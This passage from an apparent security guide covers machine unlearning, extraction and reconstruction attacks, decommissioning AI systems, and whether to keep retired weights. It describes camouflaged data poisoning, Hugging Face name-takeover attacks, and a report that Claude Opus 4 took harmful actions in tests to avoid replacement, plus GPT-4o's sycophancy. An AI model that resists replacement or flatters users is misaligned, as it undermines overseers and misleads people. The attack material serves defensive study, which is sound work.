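Many methods that researchers call approximate don't offer even this guarantee. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, note that researchers typically judge them only by tests. A simple method reverses ordinary training. It moves each weight in the direction that increases the model's error on the letters to be forgotten, *L*_F:

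*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *η* × ∂*L*_F/∂*w*

This takes much less computation than retraining, but it can damage other abilities, and it's hard to know when to stop. Suppose models trained without a letter have an average loss of 1.6 on it. If the clinic raises its model's loss to 4.0, the model will give the letter an unusually low probability, and an attacker may realise that someone tried to remove it.

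### Retraining only part of the model

The straightforward way to unlearn exactly is to start again from the original model and train it on the remaining letters. The clinic could do this occasionally, but the company that trained the original model could hardly repeat its whole training run for each request.

SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, reduces the retraining needed to remove a record by training separate models on separate parts of the data. The clinic might divide its 50,000 letters into ten shards of 5,000 and fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each. To answer a question, software averages the ten models' probabilities for each next token. Each letter affects only one model, so the clinic has to retrain only that model to remove the letter's influence.

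Slicing saves more. Suppose each shard has five slices of 1,000 letters. The software trains on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, then trains on slices 1 and 2 and saves another, and so on. If it goes through the letters once at each step, one shard requires

1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 letter readings

and all ten require 150,000. To remove a letter in slice 4, the clinic goes back to the checkpoint from before that slice and repeats the last two steps. That takes about 9,000 readings, or 6% of the total.

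The saving shrinks quickly if a patient has several letters. Ten letters scattered at random would affect an average of

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 shards

so the clinic should put all of a patient's letters in the same shard, and preferably the same slice.

SISA has other drawbacks. Ten full models take up 160 gigabytes, and the clinic has to run all of them for every answer. Each model has learned from only a tenth of the letters, so it may miss rare facts. Keeping all 50 checkpoints would take 800 gigabytes. After removing a letter from slice 4, the clinic must also destroy the two old checkpoints that had learned from it. Wu and colleagues mention a variation that merges the separately trained models, which avoids running them all at once.

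Even exact unlearning can remove only what the model learned during the training that the clinic repeats. If the original model had already learned something about a patient from a public web page, retraining it on the clinic's letters would not remove that knowledge.

### How removed knowledge can come back

An approximately unlearned model may stop repeating a letter while its weights still contain most of what it learned. Compression can undo the change. The clinic's bedside copy has only 16 possible values for each weight in a group. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves each weight by 0.002. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, only about

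0.002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%

of them will round to a different value. The other 98% will be the same in the bedside copy as if the clinic had never tried to remove the letter. The full-size model could then pass every test while the bedside copy still completes the patient's sentence. Real unlearning doesn't move every weight by the same amount, so the clinic would have to test both versions. Retraining from the original model avoids this problem because neither version has ever learned from the letter.

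Brief retraining can also bring knowledge back. Wu and colleagues cite several attacks that recovered information from approximately unlearned models, including one that trained the model further on harmless text. Liu and Mireshghallah similarly used fine-tuning to extract memorized books. They were bypassing safeguards rather than unlearning, but both safeguards and unlearning can hide text without removing it.

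Some newer methods try to make removal last by preparing for such changes. During unlearning, the software looks for the small change to the weights that would best restore the forgotten text, then adjusts the model so that even this change doesn't restore it:

minimise over *θ* the maximum of *R*(*θ* + *v*), with ‖*v*‖ ≤ *ρ*

Here, *θ* is the model's weights, *v* is a change to them no larger than *ρ*, and *R* measures how well the model remembers the text. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) cites a method of this general type that aims to resist relearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another, whose developers describe its forgetting as "almost irreversible". These methods should make the text harder to recover, but an attacker who has the weights can make changes larger than *ρ*.

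Unlearning can also activate an attack. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites research on camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data along with others that cancel their effect, so the model passes its tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples, and the poisoned ones take effect. The clinic should therefore repeat its security tests after every removal, even if the request looks routine.

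### Comparing the old model with the new one

Exact unlearning removes a deleted record's influence from the new model, but it can expose that record to someone who also has the old model. The two models differ because of the record, so comparing them can reveal information about it.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, demonstrated this on very simple models. Their clearest results came from linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a person's income, from a weighted sum of facts about them. They trained a model, removed one person's record, retrained from scratch and tried to reconstruct the record. Their attacker had the weights of both models and some public data about similar people, but none of the training data. The attack calculates

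*z* = *C* × (*β*⁺ − *β*⁻)

where *β*⁺ and *β*⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion, and *C* describes how the facts vary together, which the attacker estimates from the public data. The result is approximately the deleted record multiplied by an unknown number.

The attacker can work out that number because these models usually include a constant input of 1 for everyone. Suppose a model uses age and weight in kilograms, and *z* is (2.6, 3.2, 0.04), with the constant last. Dividing everything by 0.04 gives (65, 80, 1), so the deleted record belonged to a 65-year-old who weighed 80 kilograms.

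Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly on US census survey data from three states. Membership inference on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing, so asking for deletion could fully expose a record that would have been fairly safe if left in the data. The reconstruction attack also worked on simple image classifiers, though less precisely, and against some other classifiers it did no better than a basic comparison method.

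*Breaking the Gold Standard* extends the idea to language models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B on several datasets. They then went back to the original models and fine-tuned them again without a randomly chosen part of the data, usually 10%. Their attacker knew the beginning of each removed passage and could see both models' probabilities for the next token. The attack scores each token with

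log *q* = log *p*(new) + *g* × (log *p*(old) − log *p*(new))

where *g* sets how much weight to give the difference between the models. Suppose a removed note says that a patient has epilepsy. After the patient's name, the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 35% and "epilepsy" 30%, while the new model gives them 40% and 5%. With *g* at 2, the score *q* is *p*(old)² ÷ *p*(new):

- asthma: 0.35² ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.31
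- epilepsy: 0.30² ÷ 0.05 = 1.8

The old model alone would have produced the wrong illness. Comparing the two models gives the right one because the probability of that illness fell so sharply after the deletion. To avoid producing nonsense, the attack ignores tokens to which the old model assigned an extremely low probability.

The table gives the share of removed passages that the attacker completed exactly.

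| Removed data | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Synthetic patient notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Unlearning worked as intended on the new model, which completed almost none of the passages. For the patient notes, two-thirds of the successful extractions were possible with the old model alone. The title *Breaking the Gold Standard* therefore slightly overstates the problem with exact unlearning. Anyone with the old checkpoint was already a threat, although the new model made that threat considerably worse.

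An attacker doesn't necessarily need the old weight file. If a service reveals its models' token probabilities, the attacker could save the old model's probabilities for a patient's letter before the deletion and compare them with the new model's afterwards.

Defences had limited success. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the team had removed more than doubled the cost of retraining but only slightly reduced extraction. Adding enough random noise during training reduced the attack's success to about that of using the old model alone, but the model then performed barely better on its remaining data than before fine-tuning. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy.

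Processing deletions in batches should help the clinic hide each patient if it uses linear regression, because the difference between the models would mix several records together. Batching may not help much with a language model, since Wu and colleagues found that the amount of removed data made little difference.

The better defence is to destroy the old checkpoints, their compressed copies and their backups before putting the new model into use. The clinic can do this because it never published its fine-tuned weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't destroy copies that other people have downloaded, so releasing a corrected version may help those who kept the old one to find what the developer removed.

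### What anyone can prove about deletion

A sanitization certificate records what someone did to a particular device. The draft NIST guidelines suggest including the serial number, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verifying that an operation finished properly from validating that it actually sanitized the data. For example, someone could degauss a flash drive without any errors and leave all the data on it.

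After someone clears or purges a drive, the draft usually requires only a check for errors and of the drive's reported status, not a read-back of samples. For a purge command, the certificate's reliability therefore depends partly on whether the manufacturer implemented the command correctly. The certificate also doesn't cover a drive the clinic forgot to list, which is why the draft recommends recording media when they arrive as well as when someone erases them.

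An audit log can show that the key manager destroyed a key at a certain time. If the log also recorded every export since the key's creation, it can support a claim that no other copies exist, although it can't rule out a copy made from a server's memory. The clinic should store the log where the people who manage the keys can't edit it.

The best evidence for a retrained model is a repeatable training run. The clinic can keep the code, settings and random seeds, along with a hash of each training letter. An auditor with access to the letters can check that the removed one isn't among them, repeat the training and compare the new weights with the clinic's. Matching weights are strong evidence that the model came from the listed data. A mismatch doesn't prove that the clinic lied, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run and produce slightly different weights.

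Testing the model's behaviour gives weaker evidence. If an auditor makes 3,000 independent attempts to extract letters and none works, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A different kind of attack could still succeed. The auditor can also compare the model's loss on the removed letter with the losses of models that never saw it. A clear difference would show that unlearning had failed or gone too far, but a similar loss wouldn't prove that the model had retained nothing from the letter.

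*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* also cites work on probabilistic verification. In one approach, people plant a harmless backdoor in their own data before handing it over. If the backdoor still works after the developer claims to have deleted the data, the claim is probably false. This method suits people who write the data themselves, and patients usually don't. A developer could also remove the backdoor but keep what else the model learned from the same records.

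None of these methods can prove that no copy exists anywhere. If the patient asks for written confirmation, the clinic should state what it did with each file, backup and model, and list any copies outside its control.

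## Retiring an AI system: accounts, names and dependencies that remain

Suppose the clinic replaces its assistant and destroys every copy of the old weights. The booking system will still accept the old assistant's key, because nobody has cancelled it. A reporting program may still send requests to the old server, and a bedside device may still check for updates at an address the clinic has given up. Much of the security work in retiring an AI system is finding and closing connections like these.

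### Principle 13 of the UK code

The UK government's draft code of practice, which went out for consultation in May 2024, had 12 principles, none of which covered end of life. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), fewer than 15% of those who answered the relevant question asked for an end-of-life principle. The government added Principle 13, "Ensure proper data and model disposal", in January 2025, citing this feedback, a Council of Europe declaration and its own wish to align with other countries' work.

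Provision 13.1 applies when a developer or system operator transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model. The organisation must involve data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". A clinic that sells its model to another clinic can't follow this literally, so it should presumably hand over what the two sides have agreed on and destroy any copies it has no reason to keep. The stated aim is to stop security problems passing from one system to another. A buyer would inherit any backdoor in the weights and, if the sale included the assistant's notes, any instructions an attacker had planted there.

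Provision 13.2 covers decommissioning. The organisation must again involve data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". This wording omits the weights, even though the principle's title mentions models. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the published text of EN 304 223, also omits them. Elsewhere ETSI requires developers to protect weights that could be confidential, so the drafters knew that weights can be sensitive. Under the current wording, a clinic could delete its letters and settings, keep the 16-gigabyte model and argue that it had complied.

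The government also commissioned a guide to the code from a security architect at the technology company Kainos. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, gives four examples of how to meet 13.2:

| Retired system | What to delete | Does this include weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector that a company built on an open-access model and hosts itself | Transaction data, weights, configurations | Yes |
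| Chatbot that uses a supplier's model | Conversation logs, prompt data, configurations, fine-tuning data | No |
| Commercial language model service | Data that customers uploaded, once a notice period ends | No |
| Open-access language model | Training and test data, intermediate versions, unreleased models | Yes, for versions the developer never released |

The clinic's assistant is most like the fraud detector, so its engineers should delete the weights. But these are only examples, and Sotiropoulos allows organisations to meet the code in other ways. The government intended his guide as a basis for a companion to the European standard. ETSI published that companion in May 2025 as the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*.

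The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* address weights more clearly, describing a model as a representation of its training data and recommending a disposal method that suits that data. Following this advice, the clinic would dispose of the weights as it does patient records.

### The data custodian

The data custodian, who controls how the data is used, was called the "data controller" in the draft code. The UK government changed the name because that term already has another meaning in data protection law.

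When a clinic retires an AI system, its engineers usually know where the files are, and the data custodian knows what patients agreed to and how long the clinic must keep their records. A system can have several custodians if its data came from several places. The code requires only that custodians be involved, so copying them into an email could be enough. Sotiropoulos's chatbot and fraud examples go further by requiring custodians to approve every transfer or deletion. In a small clinic, the custodian and the engineer may be the same person, in which case someone else should check the work.

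### Access that outlives the model

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it has permission. If the clinic deletes the file containing the assistant's key, the key still works, because the booking system has its own list of valid keys. Anyone with another copy, perhaps from a backup or an engineer's laptop, can still move appointments.

Principle 13 doesn't mention keys or accounts. A clinic that deletes its "configuration details" and does nothing else could destroy its only record of a key while leaving the key valid. Another part of the UK government's code is more helpful because it limits an AI system's permissions to those it needs to function, and a retired system needs none. Batzolis and colleagues include keys that remain valid among the risks of decommissioning but don't measure how common the problem is.

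The assistant also has a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. When a receptionist leaves, the clinic's personnel office normally asks for their account to be closed, but nobody sends such a request for an assistant. Service accounts may also have passwords that never expire. Several programs may share one account, so staff hesitate to close it in case something else stops working.

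Delegated permissions are harder to find. If a doctor clicked "allow" so the assistant could read her calendar, the calendar system may record that permission under her name, and closing the assistant's own account may not cancel it. If 40 staff each gave access to their mail and calendar, the clinic has 80 permissions to withdraw.

Withdrawal may not take effect immediately either. Many systems issue a short-lived access token, which lets a program in, and a longer-lived refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewal, but an access token already issued may work until it expires. If access tokens last 60 minutes, the clinic should wait an hour after cancelling the refresh token before it treats the access as closed.

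Engineers also forget endpoints, the network addresses where a model accepts requests. They may have set up a test endpoint with weak login checks and left it running after closing the main one. A stranger could use it to query the same model, with the same chance of extracting a patient's letter.

### Names that strangers can claim

Programs often refer to a model by name, and a stranger may be able to take over that name after its owner gives it up. On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines the owner's account name with the model's own name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deleted their account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model's name.

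Until someone else registers the deleted account's name, a program that requests the deleted model gets an error, which warns its users. But a change of ownership can leave users without that warning. If a company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same programs start downloading the stranger's model, with no interruption to alert their users.

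Unit 42 tested whether it could take over abandoned Hugging Face account names to attack Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered several models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a replacement model containing a program that connected back to their machines. When the services deployed the replacements, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. On Google's service, the environment was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's, the access came with the permissions of the customer's endpoint. The researchers removed the programs afterwards.

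They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have gone and blocks their deployment. The tests prove the attack works but don't show how often criminals have used it.

Unit 42 recommends that users pin a model, which means requesting an exact version by its identifier as well as its name. If a stranger takes over the name, the download should fail because the stranger doesn't have that version. Users can also check a model once and keep their own copy. The clinic should search its code for old names, including in comments, examples and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

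Cloud storage can create a similar problem because some services let another customer claim the unique name of a storage area, or bucket, after its owner deletes it. Suppose the clinic's bedside devices fetch model updates from one bucket and send their logs to another. If the clinic deletes both while one device is still in use, a stranger who claims the names could supply a false update and receive patients' conversations from the logs. Checking the update's digital signature would block the false update, but the device would still send its logs to the stranger. Someone can take over an expired web domain in the same way, as researchers did when they bought the old addresses of the image datasets.

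### Effects on people and records

Some effects of an AI system remain in an organisation's habits and files after the system is retired. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds and gives a question for identifying each. The last column of this table shows whether each kind threatens the clinic's security.

| Kind of debris | Question to ask | Example at the clinic | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
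| Data | Do current records contain classifications the system made? | Wrong urgency labels become training data for the next model | Security (integrity) |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Nobody can sort referrals by hand when the new assistant fails | Security (availability) and organisational |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's output exists? | A nurse waits for a warning that no program now sends | Organisational, or security if the missing step was a security check |
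| Accountability | Can the organisation name who must put things right? | Nobody is responsible for the old keys | Organisational, but it leaves security faults open |
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation, even if the system never affected them? | Patients withhold information from doctors | Organisational |
| Equity | Do particular people still suffer from its past decisions? | A patient never regains a lost place on a waiting list | Organisational and legal |

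The evidence is strongest for the claims least related to security, which concern trust, responsibility and unresolved harm. Frimpong cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the tax authority select families for fraud checks between 2013 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. These facts support the claims, although much of the harm came from decisions made while the system was running.

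His other case is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company abandoned it, but no public account shows whether the tool changed how recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that he is inferring any lasting effect. He cites earlier research on how automation erodes skills, but neither case directly documents lost skills or contaminated records after a system's withdrawal.

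*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that outdated assumptions about a retired system can cause safety incidents in its successor. If the old assistant flagged drug interactions and the new one doesn't, a doctor may assume that a prescription without a warning is safe. Staff may also forget how to recognise particular failures, so the clinic should keep a written record of them. It should protect that record, since an attacker could use it against a replacement with similar weaknesses.

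Frimpong proposes a 13-step withdrawal procedure that includes a review of incidents, a way for people to challenge past decisions and a named officer responsible for the remaining risks. None of the steps covers cancelling keys, so a clinic would also need a technical procedure. He recognises that organisations have little reason to document their own failures, so he thinks adoption would depend on regulators or large customers requiring the procedure, with some legal protection for honest reporting, as in aviation.

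### Retiring the clinic's assistant

The clinic could retire its own assistant in this order:

1. Engineers make an inventory of every copy of the weights, data store, key, account, delegated permission, endpoint and storage address, and of every program that calls the assistant. One engineer works from the assistant's settings. Another works from the access lists of the booking, mail and storage systems.
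2. They freeze the system by stopping retraining, changes to settings and new notes in its memory. They also pause the automatic deletion of logs and save a record of the assistant's actions, so that the clinic can explain later why it moved an appointment. This record contains patient data, so it goes on the inventory too.
3. They move staff and programs to the replacement, then switch the old endpoint off for a trial period to see what breaks. A one-week trial has only a 7 in 30 chance, or about 23%, of catching a program that runs once a month. They should therefore also search a full year of request logs.
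4. They revoke access in the systems that grant it. They disable the service account, cancel the keys, withdraw staff members' delegated permissions and close the endpoints. They keep one separate account that can only delete the assistant's files.
5. The clinic's lawyer checks for legal holds, which are duties to preserve records for a dispute or investigation. A hold may cover some logs and not others, as OpenAI's did, so it doesn't justify keeping everything.
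6. The data custodian decides what to delete and what to archive. NCSC advises organisations to consider how long they may have to explain or defend decisions based on a model, and whether they would need its logs, weights or training data to do so. Engineers sanitize everything else, including the bedside devices, and then cancel the deletion account. Any archive needs an owner, a review date and no working keys.
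7. The clinic keeps control of its old names. It leaves its model hub account open with a notice in place of any model it published, keeps paying for its web domain and leaves its old storage buckets empty but registered.
8. Someone who did none of this work tries every old key and endpoint, all of which should fail. This person also searches the clinic's code for the old model's name and restores a backup on an isolated machine to see whether it contains anything that still works.
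9. Staff watch for attempts to use the cancelled keys and closed addresses. An attempt may come from a forgotten program or from someone with a stolen key. If one of the clinic's programs runs only once a year, they should keep watching for at least a year.

The NCSC recommends giving each model an owner and recording a suitable disposal method during development. This would make the inventory much easier for a clinic, because the engineers who built the assistant may have left by the time the clinic retires it.

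### Missed copies and steps in the wrong order

If the engineers wipe the server on Monday but plan to cancel the keys on Friday, they lose both the settings file that listed the keys and the software that monitored for unusual requests. Someone with a stolen key could move appointments until Friday, and the booking system would record the changes as normal activity by an authorised account. The engineers would also have to identify the keys from other systems' records, which may not show what each key was for.

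Revoking access while some programs still depend on the old assistant may stop appointments from going through. Staff under pressure may then turn the old account back on or give the replacement someone's personal password. Revocation therefore comes after migration and before deletion.

Deletion also misses any copy that nobody finds. Suppose one bedside device was switched off in a cupboard while engineers erased the others, and a nurse turns it on six months later. Unless the clinic has cancelled the device's key, the unmaintained model can again change bookings with its old permissions. Cancelling the key prevents this, but the clinic still needs to find the device because it contains the 4-gigabyte model and perhaps some letters.

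The clinic can use the two engineers' separate lists to estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 keys, the other finds 10, and 8 keys are on both lists. The second engineer has found 8 of the first engineer's 12 keys, or two-thirds. If that is also the share of all keys that the second engineer found, the total is about

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Suppose two engineers each list the keys used by an AI system that is being retired. One finds 12 keys and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different keys. The overlap suggests a total of about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one key is probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the engineers searched independently and that every key was equally easy to find. It would be too low if there were a key neither engineer could have seen, such as one in a former contractor's account.

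### Models that a supplier hosts

If the clinic used a supplier's hosted model instead, it couldn't delete the weights, because they would be on the supplier's servers and other customers might still be using them. Sotiropoulos's example of such a system includes hospital chatbots for health advice and appointments. The customer deletes its logs, prompts and configurations, and data custodians verify that the fine-tuning data is gone.

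Custodians can check that a file no longer appears in the clinic's account, but they can't inspect the supplier's drives or backups. If the clinic fine-tuned a private version of the model, the supplier has to delete those weights as well, and the clinic should ask for written confirmation. If the supplier also trained its general model on the clinic's prompts, deleting the clinic's files won't remove what that model learned from them.

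The clinic therefore has to settle most of this before it signs the contract. The UK government's code requires organisations to investigate outside providers and recommends that their contracts with cloud companies support its security requirements. The clinic's contract should state whether the supplier may train on the clinic's data, how long prompts, uploaded files and private models remain after deletion, and when backups expire. It should also require the supplier to give enough notice before retiring the model for the clinic to retrieve records and test a replacement.

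When the clinic retires the system, it should cancel the keys its programs used, then use an administrator's login to save any records it must keep and delete the rest. It should close the account last, because it may then lose access to the deletion controls while the supplier still has the data. If the supplier's system could also read the clinic's calendars or change its bookings, the clinic should withdraw those permissions in its own systems, which it can do without the supplier's help.

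## Whether to destroy or keep the weights of retired models

After the clinic has cancelled the old assistant's keys, it has to decide what to do with the weights. Destroying them is probably right for most small organisations, but it is permanent. If the clinic destroys them and a patient complains next year about an appointment the assistant moved, nobody will be able to rerun the model on the same letter to see what it does.

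### The case for destruction

The argument starts from theft. Nobody can steal a file that no longer exists, and the longer a file does exist, the more chances thieves have. If the clinic has a 1% chance of losing the file in any one year, the chance over 20 years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

But the owner can lower the yearly risk by keeping the retired model encrypted on a drive in a safe. If that cut the risk to 0.05% a year, the risk over 20 years would be about 1%.

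The harm from a theft also changes with time. A hacking ability that is rare today may be common in freely available models within a few years, so a thief would gain little by stealing the old model. But if the weights contain a patient's diagnosis, it stays sensitive for the patient's lifetime, and methods for extracting it will probably improve.

Personal data is therefore a better reason to destroy the weights than theft alone. This reason doesn't apply to every model, since some weren't trained on personal data and others have memorized little of it. The clinic can't be sure its model is one of these, because no test would prove that no personal data can be recovered from it.

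People who favour destruction also point out that unused models get less attention. Staff notice when a live service fails, but a problem with an archived file can go unnoticed, and the engineer who knew what the file was may have left. But an archive should be easier to monitor. A live server reads its weights constantly, so a thief's copying may not stand out, while any unscheduled access to an archived file is suspicious. This helps only if such access triggers an alert and someone receives it.

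Destroying the weights can also backfire if the clinic misses a copy, because a thief can still steal the model but the clinic can no longer easily investigate it.

### Regulators' deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sometimes makes companies destroy models built on data they obtained unfairly or deceptively, a remedy that *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) describes as algorithmic disgorgement. If a company had to delete only the data, it would keep much of what it gained from using it.

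The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, introduced broader wording. The company had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data, as Mintz quotes it. Read literally, this covers compressed copies and later models built on the first one.

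Before then, the FTC had let companies keep their models. Weil (2021), another law firm, gives the example of Google and YouTube, which kept algorithms trained on data that the FTC said they had illegally collected from children. Google paid $170 million in that case. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The FTC used the remedy again in March 2022, against Kurbo in a children's privacy case.

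South Korea's privacy regulator also announced in January 2025 that it had ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on how likely they were to miss payments (PIPC, 2025). Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied data on about 40 million users without their consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own sanctions, Edaily reported, but that case didn't concern the order against Alipay.

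The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In December 2025 it set aside an order against the AI company Rytr, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to the lawyer Krawiec. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he didn't rule them out, Law360 reported.

That same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in 2014. The settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. Clarifai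 didn't disclose how long it had used the models, and outsiders don't know whether other models derived from them still exist.

These regulators acted because of how companies got their data, not because a model was old. Such orders create no general duty for the clinic to destroy the assistant if it had a lawful basis for using its patients' letters. Without that basis, it could have to destroy even a model it is still using.

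### The case for preservation

Investigators can learn things from weights that logs don't contain. Suppose the clinic discovers in November that in March the assistant followed an instruction planted in a letter. The log records only that one occurrence. With the old model, engineers could run the same letter 1,000 times to count how often the model obeys, then search for other patients who may have been affected. But they may be unable to reproduce the incident if the clinic archived only the weights, because they would also need the original prompt, the document index as it stood in March and the software that ran the model.

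Weights could also be evidence in court. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that its GPT-4o model had emotionally manipulated users. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. If OpenAI still has the weights, an expert could test the exact version that a user talked to. Saved conversations would usually be better evidence of what the model told that user, but they can't show how the model would have responded to a different message.

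Duties to keep records mostly concern documents about a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but it doesn't list weights among the records to keep. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI covered output logs. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. A legal hold covers whatever is relevant to the dispute, which could include the model itself, so a company that receives such a subpoena should ask its lawyers specifically about weights.

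Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments. For example, checking a 2025 finding about Claude Opus 4 requires that model, which Anthropic retired in June 2026. Keeping the weights makes this possible, but outside researchers can do it only if the company runs the model for them or shares it.

Owners may also need to go back to an earlier version. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised obviously dangerous decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The possible need for a rollback is a good reason to keep the previous version for a few months after an upgrade, but not to keep a five-year-old model with outdated defences.

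Some people become attached to a particular model or build their work around it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. By October 2026 one petition to keep it had 23,930 signatures, 量子位 reports. But these users want to talk to the model, and storing its weights doesn't let them do that. The conversational warmth they miss is also hard to separate from the behaviour at issue in the lawsuits.

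The most speculative reason to keep the weights is that models might have interests. One commenter on a blog post by Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, dismisses current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". Another replies that people with severe amnesia are in a somewhat similar position, and nobody thinks they lack interests. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to retirement as well as deletion, citing evidence that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to retirement. Newer ones express less. A model's output is weak evidence of an inner preference, because training shapes what it outputs about itself. Still, if there is even a small chance that deletion harms the model, keeping the file is a precaution that costs little, provided it doesn't endanger anyone else.

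### Anthropic's commitment and other laboratories

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from that date on, but not experimental models that staff barely used.

Anthropic gave four reasons for promising to keep the weights of retired models. Users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant experiences. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when it had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to do this if retirement is less final. The idea is plausible, but the announcement includes no experiment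 showing that the promise changes a model's behaviour.

Anthropic still retires models because the cost of running them for the public rises roughly in proportion to how many it serves. Storing their weights is much cheaper, and the company calls preservation a "small and low-cost first step". It also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they express, but did not promise to act on them.

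The original promise had no exceptions, so an order like the one against Everalbum would have forced Anthropic to break it. In its later constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic allows deletion in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it. It also says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. That would mean giving them to someone else, but Anthropic doesn't name a recipient in the constitution or explain who would pay to protect them.

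Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company isn't promising this for every model. Requests to most retired models fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. Claude Opus 4.5 customers got exactly 60 days, with notice on 23 November 2026 and retirement set for 22 January 2027. In late November 2026, the same page still listed the preservation commitment.

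Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. OpenAI has made no comparable public commitment. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them. The company hadn't responded by October, according to 量子位. A developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, whether the company stores or deletes retired weights. OpenAI may well keep them without announcing it. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, which preserves them but gives up control over them.

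### How the arguments apply to three models

Suppose the clinic also retires a small classifier trained on patients' letters to sort them into urgent and routine. It can't reproduce a letter, because it only outputs a label, but membership inference might still work on it. It has little research value, and the clinic could train another one cheaply. The main reason to keep it is to investigate complaints, since it may have marked an urgent letter as routine. The clinic should keep one encrypted copy until the period for complaints ends and then destroy it, unless a legal hold applies. If the clinic no longer has the software or test letters needed for an investigation, it may as well destroy the classifier now.

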